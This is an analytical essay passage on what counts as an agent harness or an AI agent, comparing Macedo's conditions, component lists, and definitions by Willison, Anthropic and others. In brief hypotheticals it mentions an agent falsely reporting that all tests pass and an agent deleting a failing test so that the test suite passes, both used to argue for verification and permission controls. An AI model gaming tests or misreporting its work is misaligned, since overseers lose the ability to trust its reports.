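Bui's own system, OpenDev, shows the problem. It builds the system prompt and tool descriptions before it accepts any work, but a function called `refresh_tools()` rebuilds both when the set of tools changes, for instance after OpenDev discovers an external server that offers new ones. OpenDev also loads some sections of its instructions only when they become relevant, and inserts reminders during long sessions because the original instructions lose their influence.

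Bui built the prompt in advance because an earlier version, which waited until the first call to build it, caused a noticeable delay. That version also left out tools registered after the first call until someone refreshed the prompt by hand. Building the prompt early is therefore a sensible engineering choice, but it doesn't give the scaffold a permanent boundary.

The distinction seems right when applied to activities instead of parts, because assembling an agent is a different job from running it, even if a program switches between the two. That makes "scaffolding" a reasonable name for the assembly code, but it doesn't settle which parts of an agent are scaffold. For example, if the date-bug agent discovered a calendar tool after its third call and rebuilt its tool descriptions, the descriptions in the fourth context would have been assembled during the run.

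The division by time works for the agent described earlier, which has two fixed tools and fixed instructions. It fails for agents that load tools or instructions while running, or that edit their own configuration. Gertler and colleagues therefore call the whole surrounding layer the harness. Using the broader term loses a distinction, but "the system prompt" or "the trimming rule" identifies the part more exactly than "scaffold" does.

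### From horse tack to software

*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces "harness" to the Old French *harneis*, which meant equipment and armor in the twelfth century. English speakers adopted the word around 1300 for fighting gear, and by the early fourteenth century they also used it for the straps that connect a horse to a cart. The figurative verb, as in harnessing the wind, dates from the 1690s.

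Software testers borrowed the word "harness" long before language models existed. A test harness is a set of scripts and stand-ins for missing components that runs a piece of code under controlled conditions. Machine learning researchers then built evaluation harnesses, which run a system on standard tasks and score the results. The newest use of the word is in "agent harness". In Macedo's version of the metaphor, the model is the horse, the task is the cart and the harness is the tack that connects them.

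Purpose seems the best way to separate the senses of "harness". A test or evaluation harness is used to assess whatever is inside it, while an agent harness is used to get a task done. Macedo separates them by how control is exerted, arguing that it came from outside and after the fact in the older senses, whereas an agent harness exerts it during the task. That fits an evaluation harness that grades a finished answer, but not a horse's tack, which steers the animal while it pulls, or a test harness, which Macedo himself describes as controlling code during execution.

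*Agent Harness for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a broader history, though more of the technology than of the word. It starts with the test harnesses of the 1990s, such as JUnit, a tool for testing Java programs. It then adds the environments used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which standardized how a learning program receives observations and sends actions. It also includes early agent frameworks, because developers learned from their failures what could go wrong.

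The vocabulary spread quickly once agents became products. According to Barbaste and colleagues, the phrase "harness engineering" came into use in February 2026, when the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto used it in passing and Trivedy then defined it.

### Macedo's four conditions

Macedo wanted a definition that could settle whether a given system is an agent harness. His answer is software that wraps one or more language models at runtime and meets four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient. It must run an agent loop, give the model a tool interface, manage the context and include control mechanisms. Each condition has a threshold:

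| Condition | What passes | What fails | The date-bug agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | The next step depends on what the last one returned | A fixed sequence of steps | Passes: the December error led to a second edit |
| Tool interface | The model can change an outside environment | The model can only read it or suggest text | Passes: it edits `dates.py` |
| Context management | The choice of text depends on the content of the task or the latest observation | A cut that depends only on length | Fails: it removes old logs by size and age |
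| Control | A mechanism that works whether or not the model cooperates | An instruction to the model, or a mere log entry | Passes: it limits calls and checks commands |

So the date-bug agent, which looks like an ordinary small coding agent, has no harness by Macedo's definition. The first test log happened to be out of date when it was removed, but the rule for removing old logs didn't check whether they were out of date.

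Macedo argues for each condition by describing what goes wrong without it. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools that change something, the model can't act on a set of files. Without context management, old output crowds out useful information, and without control, nobody can contain the agent or tell whether it did what it claims. He is especially concerned about an agent that hits an obstacle and falsely reports success. He considers asking the model to be honest the weakest remedy, so he argues that ordinary code should check the claim against the actual state of the files.

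The control condition is much weaker than this argument suggests. A limit on tool calls satisfies it, and the date-bug agent has one, but that limit would not expose a false report. If the model had written "all tests pass" after a failed run, the harness would have found no tool request and shown the sentence to the user. A harness that reran the tests itself before accepting the answer would catch the false report, but both harnesses satisfy the condition.

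*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) leaves less room for such checks. It describes a harness that runs the tools, confines them to a restricted environment and keeps logs, but leaves all reasoning to the model and does not second-guess its outputs. A harness that fits this description could still meet Macedo's control condition, but it would not do the verification that he considers most important.

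According to Macedo, a harness does not need a second agent, training, a particular model or a user interface, although these features are common. A system either is a harness or is not, but harnesses vary in quality. He also distinguishes a harness from a guardrail, a mechanism that restricts or blocks actions, such as a list of forbidden commands or a spending limit. Guardrails are part of the harness, which also contains parts that help the agent, such as memory and retries after a failed request.

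Macedo applied his conditions to six coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Aider, Cline, OpenHands and SWE-agent. All six met the conditions, which he concedes was expected because he chose them as known harnesses.

Two of Macedo's verdicts are open to doubt. He credits Aider with control because it records each edit in a version control system, where a user can inspect and reverse it. But recording an edit doesn't change the course of the run, and he rejects log entries for that reason. Aider's limit of three rounds of corrections is better evidence of control. The doubt about SWE-agent concerns context management. Documentation from Princeton NLP, the research group behind it, describes a summarizer that starts when a command's output exceeds a set number of lines. A language model then picks out what is relevant to the problem, which should be enough to meet Macedo's standard. The documentation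 also lists a setting called Identity that can be used instead of the model. In programming, that name normally means returning the input unchanged, so whether an agent counts as a harness could depend on one line in its configuration file.

### Frameworks, SDKs, plugins and orchestrators

Macedo distinguishes the agent harness from five related concepts. One is the *agent framework*, such as AutoGen or CrewAI, which helps developers combine agents by providing roles and patterns for exchanging messages. In his account, the framework sits above the harness, which makes each agent act. A program that only passes messages between personas, none of which acts on an outside environment, is a framework without a harness.

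An *SDK* (software development kit) supplies building blocks, such as functions for defining tools, but a developer has to write the loop that runs the agent. If the kit comes with a complete loop, context management and checks, Macedo calls it a harness.

Barbaste and colleagues describe a framework as something a developer imports to build an agent, and a harness as something the developer works inside. They found that this distinction was clear in 2025 but blurring in 2026, as makers of harnesses offered them as importable kits and makers of frameworks released their own harnesses. LangChain, for example, built a harness called Deep Agents on top of its framework LangGraph. None of the eleven agents whose code they read runs on a general-purpose agent framework, so the distinction still describes how those agents work, even if it no longer separates the companies' products.

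An *editor plugin* that completes the current line of code doesn't qualify, because it suggests text but doesn't run a task. Cline also runs inside an editor, but it qualifies because it plans, edits files, runs commands and asks for approval. Macedo limits his verdict on GitHub Copilot to its inline completion, since the product now has agent modes that might qualify.

The *evaluation harness* causes the most confusion because it is also called a harness. The one for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, applies an agent's proposed changes to the code and runs tests. Barbaste and colleagues explain that an evaluation harness wraps an agent, while an agent harness wraps a model. To evaluate the date-bug agent, an evaluation harness might copy the billing software into a fresh container, pass on the user's message, wait for the agent to finish and run the tests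 again. It also has a loop, which goes from one benchmark task to the next. The inner loop, which led from the January error to the December error, is part of the agent.

One system can have both roles, as Gertler and colleagues note. Their examples of evaluation harnesses range from LM Evaluation Harness, which sends requests to a model, to Terminal-Bench, which administers interactive tasks in a terminal. Macedo's rule that an evaluation harness works after the fact is therefore too simple. It is safer to ask which program turns the model's output into the next action.

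"Orchestrator" has two meanings. Macedo uses it for software that runs predefined steps in a fixed order, also called a workflow. His example always retrieves documents, then generates an answer, then formats it, whatever the documents contain. Hugging Face, like Barbaste and colleagues, uses it for a controller that coordinates whole agents. Omnigent, from Databricks, manages eleven vendors' harnesses this way and has no editing loop of its own. Such a controller need not follow a fixed order. If a model chose which agent to start next based on the last agent's report, the controller might well meet Macedo's conditions for a harness.

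In Macedo's comparison, the loop condition alone excludes all five neighbors, though several also fail other conditions.

### The case of mini-SWE-agent

Mini-SWE-agent, the smallest of the agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied, is a harder case for the definition than Macedo's own. Researchers routinely treat it as a harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three "production harnesses": Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which they chose as the minimal one. They also write that mini-SWE-agent has no context management.

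The other descriptions agree. mini-swe-agent's own page, *Nano SWE Agent*, calls the history completely linear because every step only adds to the messages that the model receives. It recommends the larger SWE-agent to people who want to experiment with ways of processing the history. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) describes each step as going directly into the message stream.

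Mini-SWE-agent meets the other three conditions. It has a loop, its single tool can run any shell command, including one that edits a file, and it limits cost and the number of steps. It clearly fails the context management condition, because it doesn't even make the length-based cuts that Macedo considers insufficient.

Because the agent has no component that summarizes its history, an attempt ends when the history outgrows the context window. Liu and Han tested it with a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the 45 hardest tasks in a version of SWE-bench. In one run, 11 of the 45 attempts ended this way, compared with at most one for each of the two products that summarize their history. This supports Macedo's description of such systems as brittle on long tasks, but most of the overflows occurred on tasks that the other two harnesses also failed, so many of those attempts might have failed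 anyway.

Either mini-SWE-agent isn't a harness, or the condition is too strict. The second conclusion has better support.

First, a loop with no trimming is viable whenever the task fits in the context window, although Macedo argues for the condition by saying that no loop is viable without context management. In the same run, 34 attempts did not overflow, and mini-SWE-agent solves about as many benchmark tasks as Claude Code on average across models. More tasks will fit as windows grow.

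Macedo's condition also excludes methods that work. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared summarizing a long history with a language model to simply hiding older tool results, both inside SWE-agent. Hiding the results was as efficient as summarizing. It goes by age and ignores content, so a system that used nothing else would fail the condition. The condition therefore measures how sophisticated a method is, which is a poor guide to how well it works.

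Macedo doesn't apply it consistently either. He describes a minimal loop that reruns a project's tests at each step and declares success only when they pass, and says the loop satisfies all four conditions "to the letter". But he doesn't describe anything that selects what the model sees. If the loop just adds each test result to the history, it doesn't meet all four conditions, for the same reason that mini-SWE-agent doesn't.

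The definition would lose very little without the threshold. The five neighbors already fail the loop condition, so the definition would still exclude them. It would still include the weaker condition that the harness builds the context for each call. Mini-SWE-agent meets this condition with a crude policy of sending the model everything on record, so in the earlier notation the context c(s) is the same as the state s. A developer can replace that policy without changing the model.

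A defender of the stricter definition could object that any loop would meet the weaker condition, which makes the condition redundant. That is true, and the definition should be shortened by dropping it. A demanding definition might also give developers something to aim for, but Macedo already separates whether software meets the definition from how good it is, and managing context by content fits better as a measure of quality. Researchers also need a word for the software in mini-SWE-agent when they compare it with the software in Claude Code, and the stricter usage would leave them without one.

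Barbaste and colleagues can cite Macedo and still count mini-SWE-agent without contradiction, because they adopt only the core of his definition and not his four thresholds. That core is a layer that wraps a model and makes it an agent able to act on a repository (a project's collection of files).

### Conditions compared with component lists

Other researchers in 2026 have divided the harness into components without trying to set a test for membership. *Agent Harness for Large Language Model Agents* has six components, Barbaste and colleagues have seven and Gertler and colleagues have eight. The lists correspond only roughly to Macedo's conditions:

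| Macedo's condition | *Agent Harness for Large Language Model Agents* | Barbaste and colleagues | Gertler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Execution loop | Agent loop | Orchestration and planning; runtime and lifecycle |
| Tool interface | Tool registry | Tools and actions | Tool and action interfaces |
| Context management | Context manager; state store | Memory and context | Context and memory; operational knowledge |
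| Control | Lifecycle hooks; evaluation interface | Safety and permissions | Sandboxing; permission model; verification and observability |
| No direct counterpart | None | Connection to the model; coordination of sub-agents; extensions | None |

All three lists include a loop, tools, context and some form of control, so Macedo chose functions that other researchers also consider central. The lists differ on what a missing component means. *Agent Harness for Large Language Model Agents* compares 23 systems and reports that those ready for production consistently have all six components, so on its account a missing one is a sign of immaturity. Barbaste and colleagues say that every harness must reflect a decision about each of their seven subsystems, but the decision can be to leave one out, as Aider does with sub-agents. This approach describes mini-SWE-agent easily, but it can't exclude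 anything, because any program's developers could claim they omitted a subsystem on purpose. A component list therefore doesn't replace a definition, though it describes a system much better than a definition does once someone has accepted that system as a harness.

The extra detail is most useful for control. Gertler and colleagues kept a component only if it recurred across systems, had its own mechanism or way of failing, and could plausibly affect capability, safety, cost or how easily people can audit the system. They therefore separate sandboxing, which technically limits what the agent's code can reach, from permissions, which determine what the agent may do within those limits without asking.

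Suppose a sandbox confined the date-bug agent to the billing project's folder. The agent could still delete the December test, and the full test run would then pass. The sandbox would have worked as intended, and only a permission rule, such as one requiring approval to delete files, could have prevented the deletion. Conversely, an approval rule can't contain a process that has escaped its sandbox. An agent meets Macedo's control condition whether it has both protections, either one, or only a limit on calls. Meeting the condition is therefore enough to classify the agent but is little evidence of how safe it is to run.

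Nearly all the evidence behind these lists comes from coding agents. Gertler and colleagues say it is a hypothesis that their eight components apply to other work. Barbaste and colleagues' core definition is similarly limited because it refers to acting on a repository. Their eleven systems include one as a contrast to the rest, OpenClaw, a personal assistant that works through messaging services. It has no code-editing tool of its own and passes coding tasks to other agents.

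## When does such a system count as an agent?

AI researchers had trouble defining "agent" long before language models. In 1994 Michael Wooldridge, who worked on software agents, repeated Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" was as embarrassing for their field as "what is intelligence?" was for the rest of AI. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the first indexed use of the word to a 1973 paper, co-written by Hewitt, about programs that play a role on cue according to a script. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still found no standard definition.

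The date-bug agent would count as an agent under most current definitions. Definitions differ on whether simpler systems count, and on whether any existing software does enough to be called an agent.

### Tools in a loop

The programmer Simon Willison collects definitions of "agent" and once received 211 by asking on Twitter. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." This is the ordinary agent loop, and the goal gives it a stopping condition. Willison considered adding that a user sets the goal but did not, because in products such as Claude Code a model can set the goal for a sub-agent. He also saw no need to mention memory, because the record of earlier steps already provides short-term memory and a developer can add long-term memory as another set of tools.

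People can check most of this definition by reading the code, which is a large advantage over definitions based on intelligence or independence. The goal is the vaguest part. If having a goal only means that the loop stops, the requirement excludes very little, since the date-bug agent would also stop after twenty calls without repairing anything. It's also unclear whether a system that happens to answer after one search has run a loop. It's sensible to read "loop" as a description of what the harness can do, so that the same software doesn't change category from one task to the next.

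Willison offers his definition for people who build with language models, and admits that others will go on using the word differently. He considers OpenAI the biggest source of confusion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, likes to define agents as AI systems that can do work for you independently, while the company's kit for developers is much closer to tools in a loop. The two definitions can give different answers. Suppose a program has a model write an advertisement every night and then translate it, and posts the result. The program fits Altman's definition because it works independently for its owner, but it doesn't run tools in a loop, because the model never requests one.

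### Who chooses the next step?

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, would call that program a workflow, because code fixes the order of its steps. In an agent, the model directs the process and chooses which tools to use. Anthropic calls both "agentic systems". The building block for both is the "augmented LLM", a model with additions such as retrieval, tools and memory.

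The distinction helps developers choose between the two designs. A workflow is more predictable and suits tasks whose steps they know in advance. An agent suits tasks where they can't predict the number of steps, as with the date bug, where nobody knew beforehand that December would fail too. But agents cost more, and their errors can compound.

Several of Anthropic's examples are hard to categorize. One is routing, a workflow that can use a model to classify a request and send it to one of several specialized prompts. In 2024, LangChain defined an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow, meaning which step runs next. Under that definition, a router that uses a model is an agent.

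In another workflow, called orchestrator-workers, a central model breaks a task into parts and delegates them to other models. Anthropic says the central model determines the subtasks for each input, and gives the example of coding products that change many files. The code fixes only the general pattern of splitting the task, delegating the parts and combining the results. In a similar workflow, called evaluator-optimizer, one model call writes a draft and another criticizes it. Code fixes this order, but the evaluator's judgment can determine the number of rounds.

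*Workflow vs. Agent* points out that OpenAI's kit supports both kinds of control, and that many real systems mix them. It may be clearer to say which decisions the model makes. In the date-bug run, the model picked the tools, wrote the commands and decided when to finish, within the harness's limits. A router's model makes one choice from a fixed list. It is reasonable to call the first an agent and the second a workflow, but systems exist at almost every point between them.

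### Observations in, actions out

Reinforcement learning has an older and more abstract sense of the word. Its standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto, describes the problem as learning "how to map situations to actions" so as to collect as much reward as possible. The learner is the agent, and the mapping is its policy. In symbols, with o for observations and a for actions:

```
a_t ~ π( · | o_1, a_1, ..., o_t )
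```

The action at step t can depend on everything the agent has observed and done so far. In the date-bug run, a test log is an observation and an edit is an action. The model and the harness implement the policy together, because the harness controls what the model sees.

The formula alone covers a great many things. Two other textbook authors, Poole and Mackworth, count worms, thermostats and countries as agents, in a passage that Willison's *19 posts tagged "agent-definitions"* reproduces. A chatbot also qualifies if the person typing counts as its environment.

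One stricter version, in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), requires a system to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. Another, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025), is that an agent would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A thermostat fails this test because, if someone connected it to an air conditioner instead of a furnace, it would keep cooling a cold room. The date-bug agent might well pass, since the model would probably try something else if it kept seeing failures after an edit.

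According to Bent, Sutton and Barto also expect an agent to learn from its own experience. Whether the date-bug agent does so depends on what counts as learning. New test results affect what the model writes next, but they don't change its parameters, and they are lost when the session ends.

Whether the system counts as an agent can also depend on where its boundary is drawn. If the boundary encloses only the model, the actions are pieces of text and the harness is part of the environment, whereas the actions of the whole system include changes to files. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that an observer must choose a boundary, a set of causal variables, a standard for what counts as pursuing a goal and a standard for what counts as adapting before deciding whether something is an agent. It argues that these choices are arbitrary and that different choices can give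 different answers for the same system.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. That is a serious problem for a theory of what agency is, but less so for engineering. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people measure it easily once they agree on the frame. Similarly, someone who calls a piece of software an agent can say where its boundary lies.

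### An employee or an intern

In an October 2025 interview, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that people should think of an agent "almost like an employee or an intern". He said people don't give Claude or Codex the work they would give a person because the products "just don't work". In his view, they lacked intelligence, couldn't use a computer well enough and didn't remember what people told them. He expected these problems to take about a decade to fix.

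Willison had accepted 2025 as "the year of agents" the day before. He realized that Karpathy was using a different definition, and agreed that human replacements that learn continually were not about to arrive. Coding agents that run tools in a loop had already arrived. Much of the apparent disagreement was therefore about the meaning of the word, but some was about how well the tool loop worked, because Karpathy also reported that coding agents had been unhelpful on a project of his with unusual code.

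This test measures ability, so a better model could turn a system into an agent without any change to the system's design. Karpathy's verdict applies to the products of autumn 2025. The comparison is therefore a poor way to classify software, though it is reasonable for someone deciding whether to hire.

Willison also dislikes the comparison because a human employee can take responsibility for a mistake, whereas he thinks it would make no sense to put an AI agent on a performance improvement plan. Taking responsibility is separate from ability, so a system could satisfy everything on Karpathy's list and still fail this requirement.

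### Scores instead of a verdict

Other researchers measure how agent-like a system is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four scales from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far a system can act without outside direction. Efficacy is its power to affect its environment, goal complexity is how well it handles goals with many interacting parts, and generality is the range of its tasks. They worked out four profiles:

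| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The profiles have no total score, so they don't always rank one system above another. Claude with tools scores at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 on every scale, but neither Claude nor the car scores higher than the other on all four. ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher than AlphaGo on three scales, although AlphaGo is a standard example of an agent in reinforcement learning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings, so the scores describe a whole system.

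The efficacy score depends heavily on its categories. It combines three levels of impact with three types of environment. If both are numbered from 1 to 3, the score is their sum minus one, and a system that can only observe gets zero. The environments are simulated, mediated (the system affects the real world only through people) and physical. These types leave a large gap for software agents. None fits the date-bug agent, because the firm's files are real, no person carries out the edits, and no tangible objects are involved.

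*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) concentrates on one dimension, autonomy, and defines it by the user's role. From lowest to highest autonomy, the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability and from agency, which it defines broadly as the capacity to act intentionally. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. The paper places Operator, the web-browsing product that OpenAI presented as its first agent, at only the second of the five levels.

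The date-bug agent seems to belong at the top level. Its harness blocks forbidden commands automatically, so the user can only watch. If the harness required the user's approval for those commands instead, the user would become an approver and the agent would drop a level, even though the model and the loop would be the same. Because the levels separate autonomy from ability, an agent can reach the top one without being especially capable.

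The levels could help with a problem that Lassiter and Bent blame on vague definitions. They cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which people hesitated to send prompts because they didn't know how far an agent might act. If those people had been told that they would be approvers, they might have known whether the product would ask before spending their money, which they could not have learned from an agreed meaning for "agent".

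Researchers have begun to use both schemes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to sort companies' internal agents by risk, and *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) takes its four dimensions from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel.

Bent sets minimum requirements for agents and scores only the systems that meet them. An agent must make lasting changes to its environment, pursue goals through several steps of planning and action, and keep an updated representation of its environment. Bent then rates it on five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal complexity and temporal coherence (roughly, how consistent it stays over time). The requirement that awareness of the environment persist "between interactions" needs clarifying. The date-bug agent's record persists between calls but not between sessions,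 so the agent meets this requirement only if an interaction is a single call.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) has a similar structure, with five elements as "a floor, not a score". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also set a minimum: something with no goal, or no way to influence its environment, is not an agent. Scoring agency by degree therefore still requires deciding what counts as an agent at all, and the minimums differ. ChatGPT-3.5 is above zero on all four of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, while Bent's minimum excludes basic chatbots.

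### The neuro-scaffold proposal

In 2025 a LessWrong user complained that there was no good name for what AI companies were building. "LLM" seemed out of date, "frontier model" left the other models without a name, and "reasoning model" seemed to leave out agents. The post *A name for the things that AI companies are building* proposed "neuro-scaffold", for a system with two parts that feed each other:

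```
response_1 = core(prompt_1)
prompt_2   = scaffold(response_1)
response_2 = core(prompt_2)
...
```

The neural core is a generative model produced by machine learning. The scaffold is an ordinary but nontrivial program that turns the core's responses into new prompts. Along the way, it may run other programs, store data or ask the user for input.

The name describes a system's design, not its abilities. Reading the code will usually settle whether a program turns outputs into new prompts, while people can argue indefinitely about whether a system really reasons. "Neuro" echoes neuro-symbolic AI, an established term that the post avoids because a common definition mixes design with abilities such as reasoning. "Scaffold" recalls the framework builders work on, the support a teacher gives a student, and tools that generate routine code.

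An ordinary chat window is not a neuro-scaffold, because the user writes each new prompt. Adding memory features or a system prompt doesn't make it one, because these change what the model receives but don't trigger another call. A neuro-scaffold doesn't need tools or goals. A program that has a model write an advertisement and then translate it is a neuro-scaffold, so the category is about as wide as Millidge's "scaffolded LLM" and wider than most definitions of "agent".

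The post rejects "self-prompter", its strongest alternative, because "self" invites the philosophical disputes that the new name was supposed to avoid, and because the term suggests that a system writes all its own prompts, when a user often writes some of them. "Self-prompter" also describes a behavior instead of a design, so it could apply to a person, which "neuro-scaffold" could not. Adding "AI" would make clear that the term means a machine, but some people regard "AI" as hype.

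These reasons are fair, but "self-prompter" names the feature the definition depends on. A chatbot also has a neural core with plenty of ordinary code around it, but it doesn't turn its responses into new prompts. One commenter complained that "neuro-scaffold" was a mouthful and suggested neither the loop nor the connection to tools. Another restated the definition as an integration that creates capabilities beyond those of its parts, which brings back what the post had tried to leave out.

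Another reader thought the name suggested a scaffold made of neural material, when the scaffold actually surrounds the neural part. Some preferred the existing term "scaffolded LLM", and two people reported that the software industry already said "harness". Someone else thought "AI agent" would remain in use but was broad enough to leave room for narrower terms. Supporters found the proposed name clearer than the alternatives, but the 2026 papers and glossaries described earlier use "harness" and "agent".

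Another problem with the proposal is that it lists reasoning models, along with agents, as probable neuro-scaffolds. A reasoning model can write a long chain of thought and then its answer in a single call, without any program making a new prompt from a finished response.

Inside the call, the model runs in a loop, producing one token at a time and adding each to the input for the next. An ordinary chatbot's model generates text in the same way, so if this loop counts as a scaffold, the chatbots that the post excludes are neuro-scaffolds too. Not counting the loop fits the definition better, because adding a token to a text is about as trivial as a program can be. On that reading, a reasoning model without tools isn't a neuro-scaffold.

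The post may still be right about particular products. If a product lets a reasoning model search the web and continue from the results, its code turns the model's responses into new prompts. But the post is wrong to classify all reasoning models together, because the definition applies to the system around the model.

### Does "agent" promise too much?

Perrier and Bennett (2025) raise a different objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed on the mechanism. In *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, they argue that these systems struggle to meet any usual criterion of agency because they lack a stable identity. Before people can say that something plans or pursues a goal, they must be able to identify it. It has to be distinguishable from its environment and from other agents, remain the same agent within and across sessions, and avoid contradicting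 itself in what it says and does.

Perrier and Bennett attribute the problem to the language model. It keeps nothing between calls, it can answer the same prompt differently, small changes of wording can alter its behavior, and it receives everything as tokens. They acknowledge that harnesses help but don't think harnesses solve the problem. Memory only adds context, which the model may still contradict. If two agents share a model and use overlapping memory stores, it's unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one system. Tools leave logs that make actions easier to trace, but the model still chooses the tools by generating text.

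The date-bug agent's goal, for example, exists only as a sentence in the record. If a summary dropped the words "so that all the tests pass", nothing else in the system would preserve that part of the goal.

Perrier and Bennett consider the reply that only functionality matters. They concede that the practical effects are largely an empirical question, but expect considerable effects in complex, high-stakes planning. They also reject the comparison with humans and corporations, which change without losing their identity. A human persists regardless of how people describe them, and a corporation persists through stable legal practices.

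The corporate example doesn't entirely help Perrier and Bennett's case. A harness that keeps a reliable record also gives a system continuity from outside, much as a company register does, so the whole system has state even though the model is stateless. Randomness is a weak objection too, since agents in reinforcement learning routinely sample their actions. They can still answer that legal practices are far more reliable than a summary written by a language model.

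The engineering definitions don't require a system to have a lasting identity or goals of its own. A run that lasted one minute and was never resumed would meet Willison's definition. He says that humans can form their own goals and intentions, and that AI agents "can do nothing of the sort". Bent introduced "agenticness" partly to avoid the philosophical connotations of "agency", and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't require an agent to have humanlike mental states.

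The objection is much stronger against Karpathy's comparison, because people expect an employee to be the same person next month. A firm that delegates work to "the same agent" after a model update or a change to its memory needs a way to check that the agent still behaves as it did before. Perrier and Bennett propose measuring how well a system keeps its identity before, during and after deployment. Even counting agents is difficult without a standard of identity. In May 2026 Willison added to his collection Boris Mann's remark that "11 AI agents" means about as much as "11 spreadsheets" or "11 browser tabs".

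### Six systems, six tests

The table applies the main tests to six systems. The plain chatbot answers each message with one model call. The fixed prompt chain writes an advertisement and then translates it. In the chatbot with retrieval, code looks up documents for every question and adds them to the prompt. The reasoning model writes its chain of thought and answer in one call. The coding agent is the one from the date-bug run. The group consists of a lead agent and the sub-agents it starts. Most verdicts come from applying the tests' published wording, because the people who proposed the tests ruled on only some of these cases.

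| System | Willison: tools in a loop | Anthropic: model directs the process | Reinforcement learning: observation to action | Karpathy: employee (October 2025) | Bent's minimum | Neuro-scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | No | No | Yes, if the user is its environment | No | No | No |
| Fixed prompt chain | No | No, a workflow | Barely: one input, one output | No | No | Yes |
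| Chatbot with retrieval | No | No, an augmented LLM | Yes, if the user is its environment | No | No | No |
| Reasoning model without tools | No | No, it uses no tools | Yes, if the user is its environment | No | No | Listed as yes; the definition implies no |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if state need only last between calls | Yes |
| Group of agents | Yes | Yes, if a model directs the work | Yes, singly or as a whole | No | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |

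Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales give a profile of a system rather than a verdict on whether it is an agent, so they don't fit in the table. Their score for ChatGPT-3.5 applies to the plain chatbot, and their closest example to the coding agent is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools.

Calling the fixed prompt chain an agent has more support than the table suggests. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) reviewed many descriptions of agents and found that most require at least one step of program execution without user input. The chain meets this requirement when it goes from writing to translating. A company that calls such a product an agent can therefore cite common usage, though the product will disappoint buyers who expect the model to choose its own steps.

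A small change can make a retrieval chatbot an agent by Willison's definition and by Anthropic's. The developer only has to let the model request searches until it can answer, instead of running the search automatically. The chatbot still doesn't meet Bent's minimum if it only reads, because reading makes no lasting change to the environment. Macedo's conditions would exclude its harness for a similar reason. This affects real products such as Anthropic's Research feature, which mainly searches for information and which Anthropic describes as a system of several agents.

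Plaat and colleagues' survey defines agentic language models differently, as ones that reason, act and interact with other agents in a social environment. The date-bug agent works alone, so it doesn't meet the third condition. But the survey also covers systems that meet only some of the conditions, and its section on reasoning includes chain-of-thought prompting and retrieval. A paper's place in the literature on agents is therefore weak evidence that the system it describes is an agent.

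Under Anthropic's definition, whether a group of models is itself an agent depends on whether a model or code organizes the work. If a lead model decides which sub-agents to start and what to ask them, the group is an agent. If code always passes a draft from a writer to an editor to a fact-checker, the group is a workflow, even when each member is an agent because it runs its own tools in a loop.

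## Can the model and the software around it still be told apart?

Several definitions of "agent" depend on whether a model or ordinary code makes a decision. Developers have been moving decisions from code to models and from models to code, which calls into question every name that pairs a model with a scaffold or a harness, because such names imply two distinct parts. In the date-bug agent the parts are easy to tell apart, because the model is a large file of numbers, the harness is a program, and only text passes between them. The distinction is less obvious when training has shaped the model to fit one harness, or when the harness consists of sentences that a model wrote.

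### Work that moved into the model

In 2022, developers who wanted a model to reason before answering had to add "Let's think step by step" to the prompt or include worked examples. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, companies have trained models to reason without such a prompt. Typically the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The date-bug agent's instructions would have needed a line such as "Before each command, explain what you want to find out" if it had used a model from 2022. Developers using a reasoning model can leave that line out and still get the sentence about seeing the failure first.

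Some control over a model's reasoning remains in the software around it. Liu and Han turned reasoning off in the software that served Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, and ran the model on 45 hard SWE-bench tasks. The pass rate fell by 11 points, or about five tasks, in mini-SWE-agent. It rose by 2.2 points in Claude Code and 3.4 points in OpenCode, which is within the usual variation between identical runs. The long instructions in those two products may partly substitute for reasoning, but Liu and Han didn't test that.

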